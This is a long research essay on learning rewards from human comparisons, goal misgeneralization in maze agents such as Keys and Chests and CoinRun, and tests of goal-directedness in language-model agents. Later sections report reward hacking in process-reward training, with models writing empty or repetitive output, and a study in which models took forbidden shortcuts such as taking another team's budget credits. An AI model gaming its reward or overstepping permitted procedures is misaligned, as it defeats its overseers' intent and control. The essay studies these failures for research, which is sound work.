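Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem assumes two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must imagine every clip continuing under the same policy and transition probabilities, and believe that where a clip ends has no effect on what happens in the very long run. Their other beliefs about the environment can be mistaken.

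The theorem then shows that some reward and some V together account for all the person's choices between clips, and that any reward that does so, with whatever V accompanies it, also expresses the person's preferences between complete futures. The proof uses the true reward minus its long-run average as the reward, and the expected total of that difference as V. Subtracting the average doesn't change the preferences between complete futures, because the average is the same for every state.

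Marklund and Van Roy show that no essentially different reward would fit by comparing long clips with the same ending. One clip repeats a single state-action pair. The other mixes the best and worst pairs, and the proportion at which the person is indifferent between the two clips determines the reward of the repeated pair. The mixture serves the same purpose as the gambles in Amin and Singh's experiments. But the proof allows clips with any sequence of states and actions, including some that could never occur in a real maze.

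A test of the method used two simulated people and a robot on a five-by-five grid. Both people wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one correctly believed that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The second person therefore valued all the corners highly. Although the two people made different choices, the method recovered the same reward from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

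That error is still fairly large. Only one of the 25 squares has a reward, so an estimate of 0 everywhere would have an error of just 0.2. In the three-state example, the agent goes wrong if the proxy overestimates the instrumental state by about 2 per cent of the range of rewards. That is a fifth of the error in the simulation. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A neural network can generalise between similar states, so it may need fewer comparisons per state than this grid did, but the simulation doesn't test that.

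Learning was slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations then influenced the choices more. It was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, which removed that influence. An engineer who can choose the clips could therefore collect better data by using ones that end in the same state. But the simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed, which real people may not do.

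One alternative is that people judge how good each decision in a clip was. Knox and colleagues modelled this with the *cumulative advantage*, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy compared what an agent would learn under each assumption, given unlimited data and correct knowledge of the environment:

| How the person chooses | Program assumes only the clip's rewards count | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
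|---|---|---|---|
| By the clip's rewards | Right | Can be wrong | Right |
| By cumulative advantage | Right if the person's beliefs are correct | Right if the person's beliefs are correct | Right if the person's beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right |

"Right" means that the learned reward leads to the behaviour the person wants. The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. It includes the usual model as the special case in which V is zero everywhere, so if people turn out not to look ahead, its only drawback is that it needs more data.

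### Bonuses that the agent has to repay

Potential-based shaping gives the agent a reward for reaching a means without causing this kind of harm. In the three-state environment, suppose the agent gets an extra 6 on entering the instrumental state and loses 6 on leaving. It gets nothing more for staying, whereas the plain proxy gives it the extra 6 again at every step.

Cumulative advantage works in a similar way. If the agent's reward is the advantage of each action, it earns 0 for the best action and less for any other:

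| Policy | True average | Plain proxy (5 at the instrumental state) | Bonus repaid on leaving | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Stays at the instrumental state | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1.97 |

Using the advantage lowers every average by the same 0.97, so the order of the policies does not change. Marklund and Van Roy prove more generally that, with discounted rewards, replacing the reward with the advantage changes the value of every policy by an amount that depends only on the starting state.

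The mild view is therefore right about feedback that rewards progress and penalizes losing it equally, but wrong about feedback that rewards the agent merely for being in a promising position. In practice, the two kinds of feedback may be hard to keep separate. Marklund and colleagues report a finding by Knox and colleagues that agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage did poorly in a set of time-limited tasks.

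### Measuring the effect in a real reward model

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only their three-state environment, and they leave a general theorem for later work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They have not measured the size of the effect in practice. Marklund and Van Roy's model is also limited because it assumes that the person has fixed beliefs about the environment and sees everything relevant to the reward.

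Training language models to solve mathematics problems provides some related evidence. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the final answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters on such scores. When they added up the scores of future solution steps in the standard way, training collapsed at its 25th step. By the 80th training step, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. The model had learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem.

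When *Stop Summation* instead valued each solution by its worst step, so that extra good steps earned nothing, accuracy rose to 49.3 per cent. At training step 270, however, the model began to exploit the scores in another way, by giving empty or irrelevant answers. Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised accuracy to 53.3 per cent. These results show that how a learner adds up rewards for steps can matter a great deal. However, the scores measured whether steps were correct, not how much future success a person expected from them. The model could also avoid low scores for wrong solutions by not attempting any, so rewarding means was not the only cause of the exploitation.

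Other training runs have failed in similar ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into needless steps when the average score per step counted towards their reward. When a different rule divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for writing critiques similar to people's, and it learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgement fell.

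A direct test of conflation would need a task with a known true score, a final reward that is slow to reach again, and an intermediate state where the agent can linger. Researchers could collect choices between short clips from people and from a simulated judge that counts only the true reward inside each clip. They would fit the usual model to both sets, and the bootstrapped return to the people's choices alone. Regressing each learned reward on the true reward and the value function would estimate beta, the share of the total weight that falls on value. It would also show how much of the learned reward neither explains.

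The researchers would then train an agent on each learned reward long enough to exploit it, compare the true scores, and repeat the experiment with a shorter wait. If people's choices gave a much higher beta than the simulated judge's, people's expectations would explain the difference. If the two were similar, the learning program would be the more likely cause, and a better model of human choice would not be enough to fix it. If the mild view is right, the agents trained with the usual model should score about as well as the others even when the wait is long. If Marklund and colleagues are right, those agents should linger at the intermediate state when the wait is long and recover when it is short.

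## Whether trained agents come to want the intermediate object itself

An agent can learn to pursue an intermediate object, such as a key, for its own sake even when its reward is correctly specified. Suppose an engineer rewards an agent only for opening chests, trains it until it does this well, and then moves it to a maze with more keys than it needs. If the agent wants keys only to open chests, it will collect the ones it needs and ignore the rest. Some trained agents collect them all, perhaps partly because of how they learn from delayed rewards.

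### How value passes from the chest to the key

Many reinforcement learning programs use temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate of each state's value and adjusts it after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + gamma × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when a step turns out better than the program estimated. The program uses its estimate for the next state in place of all later rewards, so it can learn from each step without waiting for the run to end.

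Suppose the agent walks from the start to the key, then to the chest, and opens it for a reward of 1. Gamma is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all the estimates begin at 0. Three updates carry the chest's value back to the start:

- In the first run, only the last step earns anything. The estimate for standing beside the chest rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.
- In the second run, having the key leads to a state with an estimate of 0.50. The estimate for having the key rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.50, or about 0.23.
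- In the third run, the start leads to a state with an estimate of about 0.23, so its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10.

The other estimates keep rising in the meantime:

| | Start | Key in hand | Beside the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one run | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After two runs | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After three runs | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many runs | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

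The final 0.90 is correct as long as the chest is there. But nobody could tell from the number alone where it came from, because an agent rewarded for keys could store the same one.

Now suppose someone empties the chest, and the agent can choose at the start between the key and a snack worth 0.5. The first wasted trip lowers only the agent's estimate for standing beside the chest. The estimate for having the key stays at 0.90, then falls to 0.68 after the second trip and 0.45 after the third. The agent then prefers the snack, because the key's estimate is below 0.5. An agent that planned ahead and knew the chest was empty would not have made any of these trips. If the engineer switches off learning after training, as is common in tests, the estimate stays at 0.90 and the agent keeps choosing the key.

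Large programs use a neural network instead of storing a separate number for every state. The network estimates the value of a new maze from its resemblance to earlier ones. If chests were plentiful in the earlier mazes, the network could learn that each key adds about 0.9 to future reward. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, it would then estimate a future reward of about 9 from the keys, although no agent could earn more than 3.

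Planning can avoid this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, a program that learns to predict how its actions change the world and how much reward each state brings. Before each step, it compares many possible sequences of actions by their predicted total reward. If its predictions were right, it would predict that a spare key leads to no further chest. But Ngo and colleagues point out that if such a planner had learned a biased reward, better predictions about the world would only make it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

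### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett proposed a game for studying this in 2019. It has the same rules as the earlier maze, but with many keys and chests. Only opening a chest earns a reward. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. An agent that goes from key to key will run into chests on the way, so it has little need to look for them. After training, the experimenter makes keys plentiful and chests scarce.

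Barnett compared this with the human appetite for calories, which were scarce when it evolved and are now abundant. He suggested judging the result by comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaves more like the key collector, it has probably learned the wrong goal.

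In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it got distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying to reach them while chests were still unopened.

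This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. An agent that walked into walls in the new mazes would instead show a loss of capability. Langosco and colleagues compare the cause to what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, the kind of ambiguity that new environments can remove.

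They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One possible reason they give is that this proxy goal is less sparse than the intended one. In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, a perfect agent picks up five keys and opens five chests. But an agent early in training, which wanders about, will often find a key and then fail to reach a chest, so it picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

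The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent never received a reward for picking up a key. Temporal-difference learning could explain why it would still learn to seek keys. Once the agent has learned that keys lead to reward, finding one produces a positive prediction error, which immediately reinforces the actions that led to it. Langosco and colleagues did not vary how sparse the proxy was, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

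An agent can learn to rely on a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the trained agent still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

### Telling an agent from a device

Calling key collection a goal assumes that the agent has goals at all. Langosco and colleagues test this assumption with a method from work by Orseau and colleagues in 2018, which compares two kinds of explanation for a path. An *agent* heads for some goal, with occasional random moves. A *device* follows a fixed rule that links what is in front of it to an action, such as "turn left at a wall". The observer calculates

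probability of the path if it came from an agent = sum over goals of (prior of the goal × probability of the path given that goal)

and the same sum for devices, with rules in place of goals. If the first total is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. Goal misgeneralization then means that the test reward is low but the agent's paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

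A path of twenty moves on a grid of 400 squares shows why the comparison works. If the agent chose each move at random from four directions, the path would have a probability of 1 in 4²⁰, or about 1 in a trillion. If the observer instead assumes the agent is heading for a particular square, they only have to pick that square out of 400 to predict most of the moves.

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four types of path on a 20-by-20 grid. The figures for the two explanations are negative logarithms, so lower numbers mean that the path is more probable:

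| Type of path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified the misdirected paths as goal-directed and the wandering ones as produced by a device. But Langosco and colleagues scripted all these paths, so none came from a trained agent. The comparison was also easy. Fifty moves picked at random among four directions have a negative log-probability of 69, the same as the device's figure for the wandering path, so the device explanation did no better than chance. A skilled habit such as "walk to the nearest key" would be a harder case, and the test would probably classify it as goal-directed, because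 the paths it produces lead efficiently to keys.

The method can also use Bayes' rule to rank an agent's possible goals. Each goal in this experiment was a single square, so the observer would first have to add "keys as well as chests" to the list of candidates, as with the gems earlier. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

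### When the policy and the learned values disagree

An agent that clearly pursues something may still not have one goal that explains all its parts. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

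The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, like those in Keys and Chests, has an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates value. During training, the actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

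They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time. With no exceptions in 114 cases, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3 per cent.

This agent's behaviour suggests that it wanted to go right, while its value estimates suggest that it wanted to reach the wall. The engineer had rewarded neither. Only the actor chooses actions when the agent runs, so "going right" predicts the behaviour better. Looking inside an agent can help to separate explanations that fit the same behaviour, but it can also uncover a goal that the agent doesn't act on.

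The agent that learned to go right seems to have had a weak attraction to coins as well. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, allowing for accidental hits. The trained agent missed it less often than that, even though the coin had always been at the end during training. Similarly, the agent in Keys and Chests kept opening some chests, so its behaviour fits a mixture of goals better than a desire for keys alone.

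### Training on the mazes that separate the goals

If the problem arises because training mazes rarely contain spare keys, adding more mazes that do could reduce it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But engineers need to know which proxy an agent will learn in order to know which levels to add.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find *distinguishing* levels automatically. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. In the paper's version of Keys and Chests, a mouse collects keys and opens chests in a 13-by-13-tile maze. Mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests are mostly non-distinguishing, because the mouse needs every key. When there are 10 keys and 3 chests, most mazes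 are distinguishing, because a mouse that also values keys will make long detours for keys it can't use.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose 1 per cent of them are distinguishing and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can be perfect in the other 99 per cent, so it loses at most 0.01 on average even if it scores 0 in every distinguishing maze. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it could stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this, but their proof shows only that training could end with such a policy, not how likely that is.

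Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the agent's actual return. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. A key-hoarding agent has high regret in mazes with spare keys, so the adversary will keep choosing them until the hoarding stops. This is called minimax expected regret because the agent minimises the maximum regret that the adversary can find.

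Because the agent can see the whole maze, a single policy could be optimal in every maze and so have zero regret. If training gets within 0.02 of that ideal, the agent's expected regret is at most 0.02 even on the worst choice of mazes, and therefore at most 0.02 on any mazes it meets later that the adversary could have chosen. This guarantee depends on the adversary being nearly perfect.

Real adversaries are more limited. Prioritized level replay samples new mazes from the ordinary mix and stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also edits the stored mazes by changing walls or moving objects. In the main experiments, these edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so they could vary a maze that already had spare keys but could not add spare keys to a maze without them.

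The program also has to estimate the best possible return. It can use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze, or it can calculate the exact answer. With three openings possible, there are 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 orders in which to collect the keys and chests that matter, few enough for a computer to check them all. In Keys and Chests, the choice made a large difference:

| Training method | Result in Keys and Chests |
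|---|---|
| Fixed mix of mazes | Misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of the mazes had spare keys |
| ACCEL with the exact best return | Robust at every share tested above zero, down to 1 maze in 100,000 |
| ACCEL with the highest return so far | Did worse than the fixed mix |

The last method failed because it estimated the best possible return from experience, and an agent that has always hoarded keys has never seen how well it could do. If the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a maze, the program treats one chest as the maximum and estimates a regret near zero. It then discards the maze, even though the true regret is almost two chests and the maze would have corrected the agent. The method worked better in two simpler games, where a mouse only had to find cheese.

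Hoarding also reduces the agent's return only slightly if the agent finishes in time. The experiment used a discount factor (gamma) of 0.999 and a limit of 128 steps. A mouse that opens three chests after 20, 40 and 60 steps earns a discounted return of 2.89. If it gathers all the keys first and opens the chests after 100, 110 and 120 steps, it still earns 2.69. If it runs out of time after opening the first chest, it earns only 0.91. Most of the pressure against hoarding therefore comes from chests left unopened at the end, because delay alone lowers the return so little.

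To check whether poor scores came from pursuing keys, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The test mazes have only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably prioritised them too much. On average, agents carried more keys under the training methods that led to low returns. All the methods except training solely on spare-key mazes also produced agents that did well where keys were scarce, so a general lack of skill can't explain the failures.

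These results count against the idea that agents inevitably come to value the means when the reward arrives late. Networks of the same kind, with the same reward, hoarded keys or left them depending on the mazes they had trained in. An agent that stops hoarding might now treat keys purely as a means, or it might have learned a rule for when to stop collecting them. We can't tell which by testing it in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests if it trained on exactly those numbers.

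### Whether means harden into ends

Researchers have debated the wider question mostly in online forums. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a widely discussed 2022 post, Turner argues against assuming that a trained agent seeks reward. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding an agent for putting away trash strengthens whatever internal processes led it to recognise the trash, go to it and put it away. He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value the reward signal, and that the reward function does not describe how good outcomes are from the agent's point of view.

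In the maze, a reward for opening a chest strengthens the processes that found the key as well as those that found the chest. Nothing requires the agent to treat the key as a means and the chest as an end. It is therefore unsurprising that the agent hoards keys, since collecting them led to reward in training.

According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disputes the scope of the claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest example is a planner such as PlaNet, which picks actions by their predicted reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* defends a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a policy trained by current methods does not *necessarily* act to maximise its reward function. Keys and Chests is good evidence for the narrow version, because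 the agent knew how to open chests but left them closed to collect keys that earned no reward. It doesn't support a claim about all trained agents, and a planner that had learned a mistaken reward could also hoard keys.

Richard Ngo goes further and questions the distinction between means and ends. In his comment *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, he compares values to genes. Some genes evolved early, and later ones had to be compatible with them. No gene is "terminal", and evolution could in principle replace the early ones, but it would be hard to avoid breaking everything that came to depend on them. Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies "become crystallized" and lead to further strategies.

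One reply is that this predicts too much, since many people do a job for years without growing to love it. People also often love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose. Ngo answers a related worry, that new goals can only compete with old ones, by comparing goals to employees. A company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, and in his view a mind can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree. His critic asks why a new goal is needed at all, when in small cases an agent can work out what to do directly from what it already wants.

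Temporal-difference learning suggests when each side might be right. A learned value persists unless later experience contradicts it. In mazes with scarce keys, every key is useful, so the agent never has a reason to lower its estimate of a key's value. If it stops learning when training ends, it can't lower that estimate afterwards either. People keep learning, so a job that stopped paying would soon lose much of its appeal, which fits the observation that many jobs remain a means to an end. But this account concerns what an agent pursues, while the objection about unloved jobs also concerns what people enjoy, and a stored value doesn't show whether someone enjoys a thing.

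People can also change how much they value a means without first being disappointed by it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx builds this into a model of learning that treats reward signals as evidence about value, so new information can directly change what someone wants. In his example, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. Such an agent could stop valuing keys as soon as it learned that the chests were empty, whereas the simple learner above had to make three wasted trips.

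Turner's picture doesn't explain how an agent could do this. Some of its supporters describe an agent as a collection of "shards", learned drives that become active in particular situations. Ngo, posting as ricraz in *ricraz's shortform*, complains that these supporters neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from such a collection. The key-hoarding agent may not have become rational in this way. It may have one drive towards keys and another towards chests, but nothing that counts how many keys the chests require.

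Ngo and colleagues expect the issue to matter more as systems become more capable. They think that, other things being equal, agents are more likely to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce a goal of acquiring them, much as the mazes reinforced collecting keys. This is a conjecture in a position paper, and a toy maze gives it only modest support. Ngo and colleagues also leave open how much agents without an explicit planner plan internally towards goals, though they cite a simple car-racing agent that learned to predict the results of its actions without being trained to do so.

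### Desire, habit or poor planning

Three explanations for key-hoarding remain. The agent may like keys, it may collect them out of habit, or it may want only chests but plan poorly, overestimating how many a spare key will help it open.

The agent finds its way to keys through mazes it has never seen, which rules out the crude habit of repeating a memorised route. It could still have a more flexible habit of going to any key in sight. The agent also tries to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory, which seems to favour this explanation, since no sensible plan for opening a chest includes doing so. But an agent that mistook the pictures for real keys could do the same under any of the three accounts.

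Poor planning is also a plausible explanation. Both sets of agents trained with a gamma of 0.999, so a chest opened 50 steps late kept 95 per cent of its value, and the agents had little reason to learn precisely when a detour is too long. Some of what looks like hoarding is good planning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a short detour to pick up several keys can be best if it speeds up the later chests. A lack of information is a less likely cause, at least in their version, because the mouse can see every wall, key and chest, and its own inventory.

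Langosco and colleagues could extend their CoinRun analysis by checking whether the critic's estimate rises when an agent with enough keys picks up another. A rise would point to a mistaken forecast of reward. But it would be supporting evidence at best, because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose actions, and in CoinRun the two had learned different things.

A better test would keep the number of keys at ten and reduce the chests one at a time from ten to none. The experiments so far compare only two proportions, which can't show whether the agent's interest in keys depends on the chests:

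| What the agent does as chests become fewer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Collects about as many keys as there are chests | Keys are a means, and it plans well |
| Collects too many, but fewer as the chests decrease and none at zero | Keys are a means, and it overestimates their use |
| Collects every key at every step, including zero | It values keys themselves, goes to them from habit or makes a forecast that ignores chests |

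The agent must train on mazes that always have more chests than keys, as in the original experiment, because practice with spare keys could remove the behaviour under study. The experimenter would also have to let runs continue when no chest is left, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues end a run once the mouse has opened every chest it can.

If the agent collects every key throughout, the experimenter could next place a spare key and the last chest in opposite directions and lengthen the walk to the key. An agent that values keys should stop going for the key beyond some distance, and that distance should be shorter when the chest is nearer or time is short. An agent that goes to any key in sight out of habit would do so regardless of what it was giving up. Running the two hand-written agents that Barnett suggested would show how an agent with each goal behaves at every distance.

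A reward forecast that ignores chests would be the hardest to tell apart from a desire for keys. If a network adds 0.9 to its forecast for each key, whatever else is in the maze, it will make the same choices as an agent that gets 0.9 from the key itself. Giving the agent new information could distinguish the two, as in outcome devaluation. The experimenter could let it learn, in rooms without keys, that grey chests are always empty, and then put it in a maze with ten keys and only grey chests. If it left the keys alone, it must have wanted them for what they opened. If it collected them, it might value keys themselves, or it might be unable to combine what it had learned about grey chests with what it had learned about keys.

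## Whether behaviour alone is enough for language-model agents

Some of these tests are easier to run on language models. An experimenter can add a key, remove a door or say that a chest is empty by editing a few words of the model's instructions, and can also record the model's internal activity while it decides. Researchers disagree about whether they need those recordings. Some hold that an agent's goals are whatever best predicts its actions, so observing enough well-chosen behaviour is sufficient to identify them. Others think a capable agent could behave well throughout a test for reasons that only its internal workings would reveal.

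### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the key test to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model receives the whole maze as text, reasons in writing and then chooses one step. Its instructions are to reach a goal tile in as few steps as possible, so the goal tile corresponds to the chest.

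In the first maze, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the model needs a key to open it. The second maze has no door, so the key is useless. The third has two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the researchers compared it with an identical maze without the key. They ran each test about 100 times:

| | Key needed | Door removed | Two equal paths | Two equal paths, no key |
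|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves on a shortest route | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The first column shows that the model can use a key as a means to an end. When the door was removed, the model took the key far less often, as we would expect if it had been taking the key mostly to open the door. But it still took the key in 17 per cent of these runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

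### What chance would give

With two equally short paths, a model that ignores keys would pick one up in 50 per cent of runs if every run followed exactly one path. At that rate, the chance of 67 or more pickups in 100 independent runs is less than one in a thousand. But more than a quarter of the runs never reached the goal. If those runs wandered over both paths, a model that ignores keys would pick one up in about 64 per cent of all runs, and if they covered neither, in about 36 per cent. The observed 67.3 per cent is hardly surprising if the baseline is close to 64 per cent.

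The maze without the key could have supplied the right baseline, but the researchers don't report how often the model crossed the tile where the key would have been. Routes with and without the key overlapped by only about 66 per cent on average. This is weak evidence that the key affected the route, because the model might also take different paths on two runs of the same maze. The fall in the success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent amounts to about four runs, which could easily be chance.

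The 75 per cent figure has a similar problem. In a corridor with the goal ahead and the key behind, any backward step goes towards the key, so even a model that ignored keys would score 100 per cent. If the key were also ahead, the same model would score 0. Again, the missing comparison is how often the model's mistakes lead towards the same tile when it is empty.

If the key lay off the shortest route, it is harder to explain by chance why the model took it in 17 per cent of runs. But only 2.8 per cent of moves in that maze were non-optimal. Even if all of them occurred in runs where the model took the key, they would make up about a sixth of the moves in those runs, or one or two moves in a ten-move run. Either the model went only slightly out of its way, or the key sometimes lay on a shortest route.

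### Training associations or the instructions

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and does not always suppress this association when keys are irrelevant to the task. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the model fetched useless keys because it applied a rule from the prompt without checking for a door. The prompt explains how keys and doors work and includes, under the word "Important", the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." The researchers had also set the model's reasoning effort to "low", which makes this mistake more likely.

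Two changes to the prompt would help to separate these explanations:

| Change | If associations are the cause | If the instructions are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Call the object a "stone" but keep the rules | Takes it less often | Takes it about as often |
| Call it a key but leave out the rules | Takes it about as often | Takes it less often |

Even clear evidence for associations would leave the original question open. An association could work as a habit of going to keys, or as a weak liking that competes with the goal. Lengthening the detour would help tell these apart, as with the earlier agents.

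Poor navigation complicates all these comparisons. In the ordinary mazes without keys, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on 7 by 7 grids, but only 78.7 per cent were on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the drop seems to come from difficulty rather than from a dislike of particular layouts. An observer who treated every wrong turn as a preference would wrongly attribute more preferences to the model as the mazes grew.

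### What the probes recovered

The researchers trained probes to find out what the model "believed" about the maze. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as what is on a given tile, from a model's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again after it finished reasoning but before it gave its move.

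Before the model reasoned, the best probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of tiles correctly, depending on maze size. It placed the agent and the goal within two tiles of their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but often missed walls. After the model reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

A second probe predicted the model's next moves from its activity. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using activity from after, against 25 per cent for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate with the activity from before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the maze towards the next step. But the evidence for long plans is weak, because the probe predicted the first five moves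 correctly only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is too easy a standard. If one run in five began with five steps in the same direction, always guessing the most common direction would be right at least 5 per cent of the time.

The probes were more useful for explaining mistakes. The researchers used the probe to reconstruct the maze, with the agent and the goal in their most probable positions according to the probe, and worked out the best move there. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some apparent lapses may therefore come from an imprecise internal representation of the maze rather than from a different goal. But the reconstruction doesn't capture all the information the model has, since overall the model's moves fitted the real maze better.

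None of this shows whether getting the key was one of the model's goals. The probes could label a tile only as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding, and the test mazes had no keys. Adding a "key" label would not be enough either, because any model that reads the maze correctly has to represent the key's position, just as it represents the walls, whether or not getting the key is one of its goals.

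A better candidate would be an internal state that marks the key as the present target and affects what the model does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for similar states, which encode the next subgoal of a task, such as one part of a sorting program, separately from the exact words the model is about to write. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, the paper defines a goal as a state that the model commits to before acting, can reach by different means, and keeps until it has finished. A key that the model needs for a door could have all three properties, so finding such a state would show that the key was a goal but not that it was a terminal one. To show that it was terminal, researchers would have to remove the door and see whether the state still appeared.

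Researchers would also have to show that the state influences the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues tested this in mazes without keys, using a method called activation patching. They replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once changed the move, but doing this for the symbols that describe the maze comes close to showing the model the other maze. The probes therefore recovered information that was present in the model, but Arghal and colleagues have not yet shown which part of it the model uses.

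### Shortcuts with and without a use

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used behaviour alone to study a more practical kind of means. Ten language models were given seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The shortcuts resemble means that many theorists expect very different agents to pursue, including acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.

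The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model. This gave 1,680 runs, 210 of each version, and models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows how these were distributed. The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure, and the others follow from its reported differences and total:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
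|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
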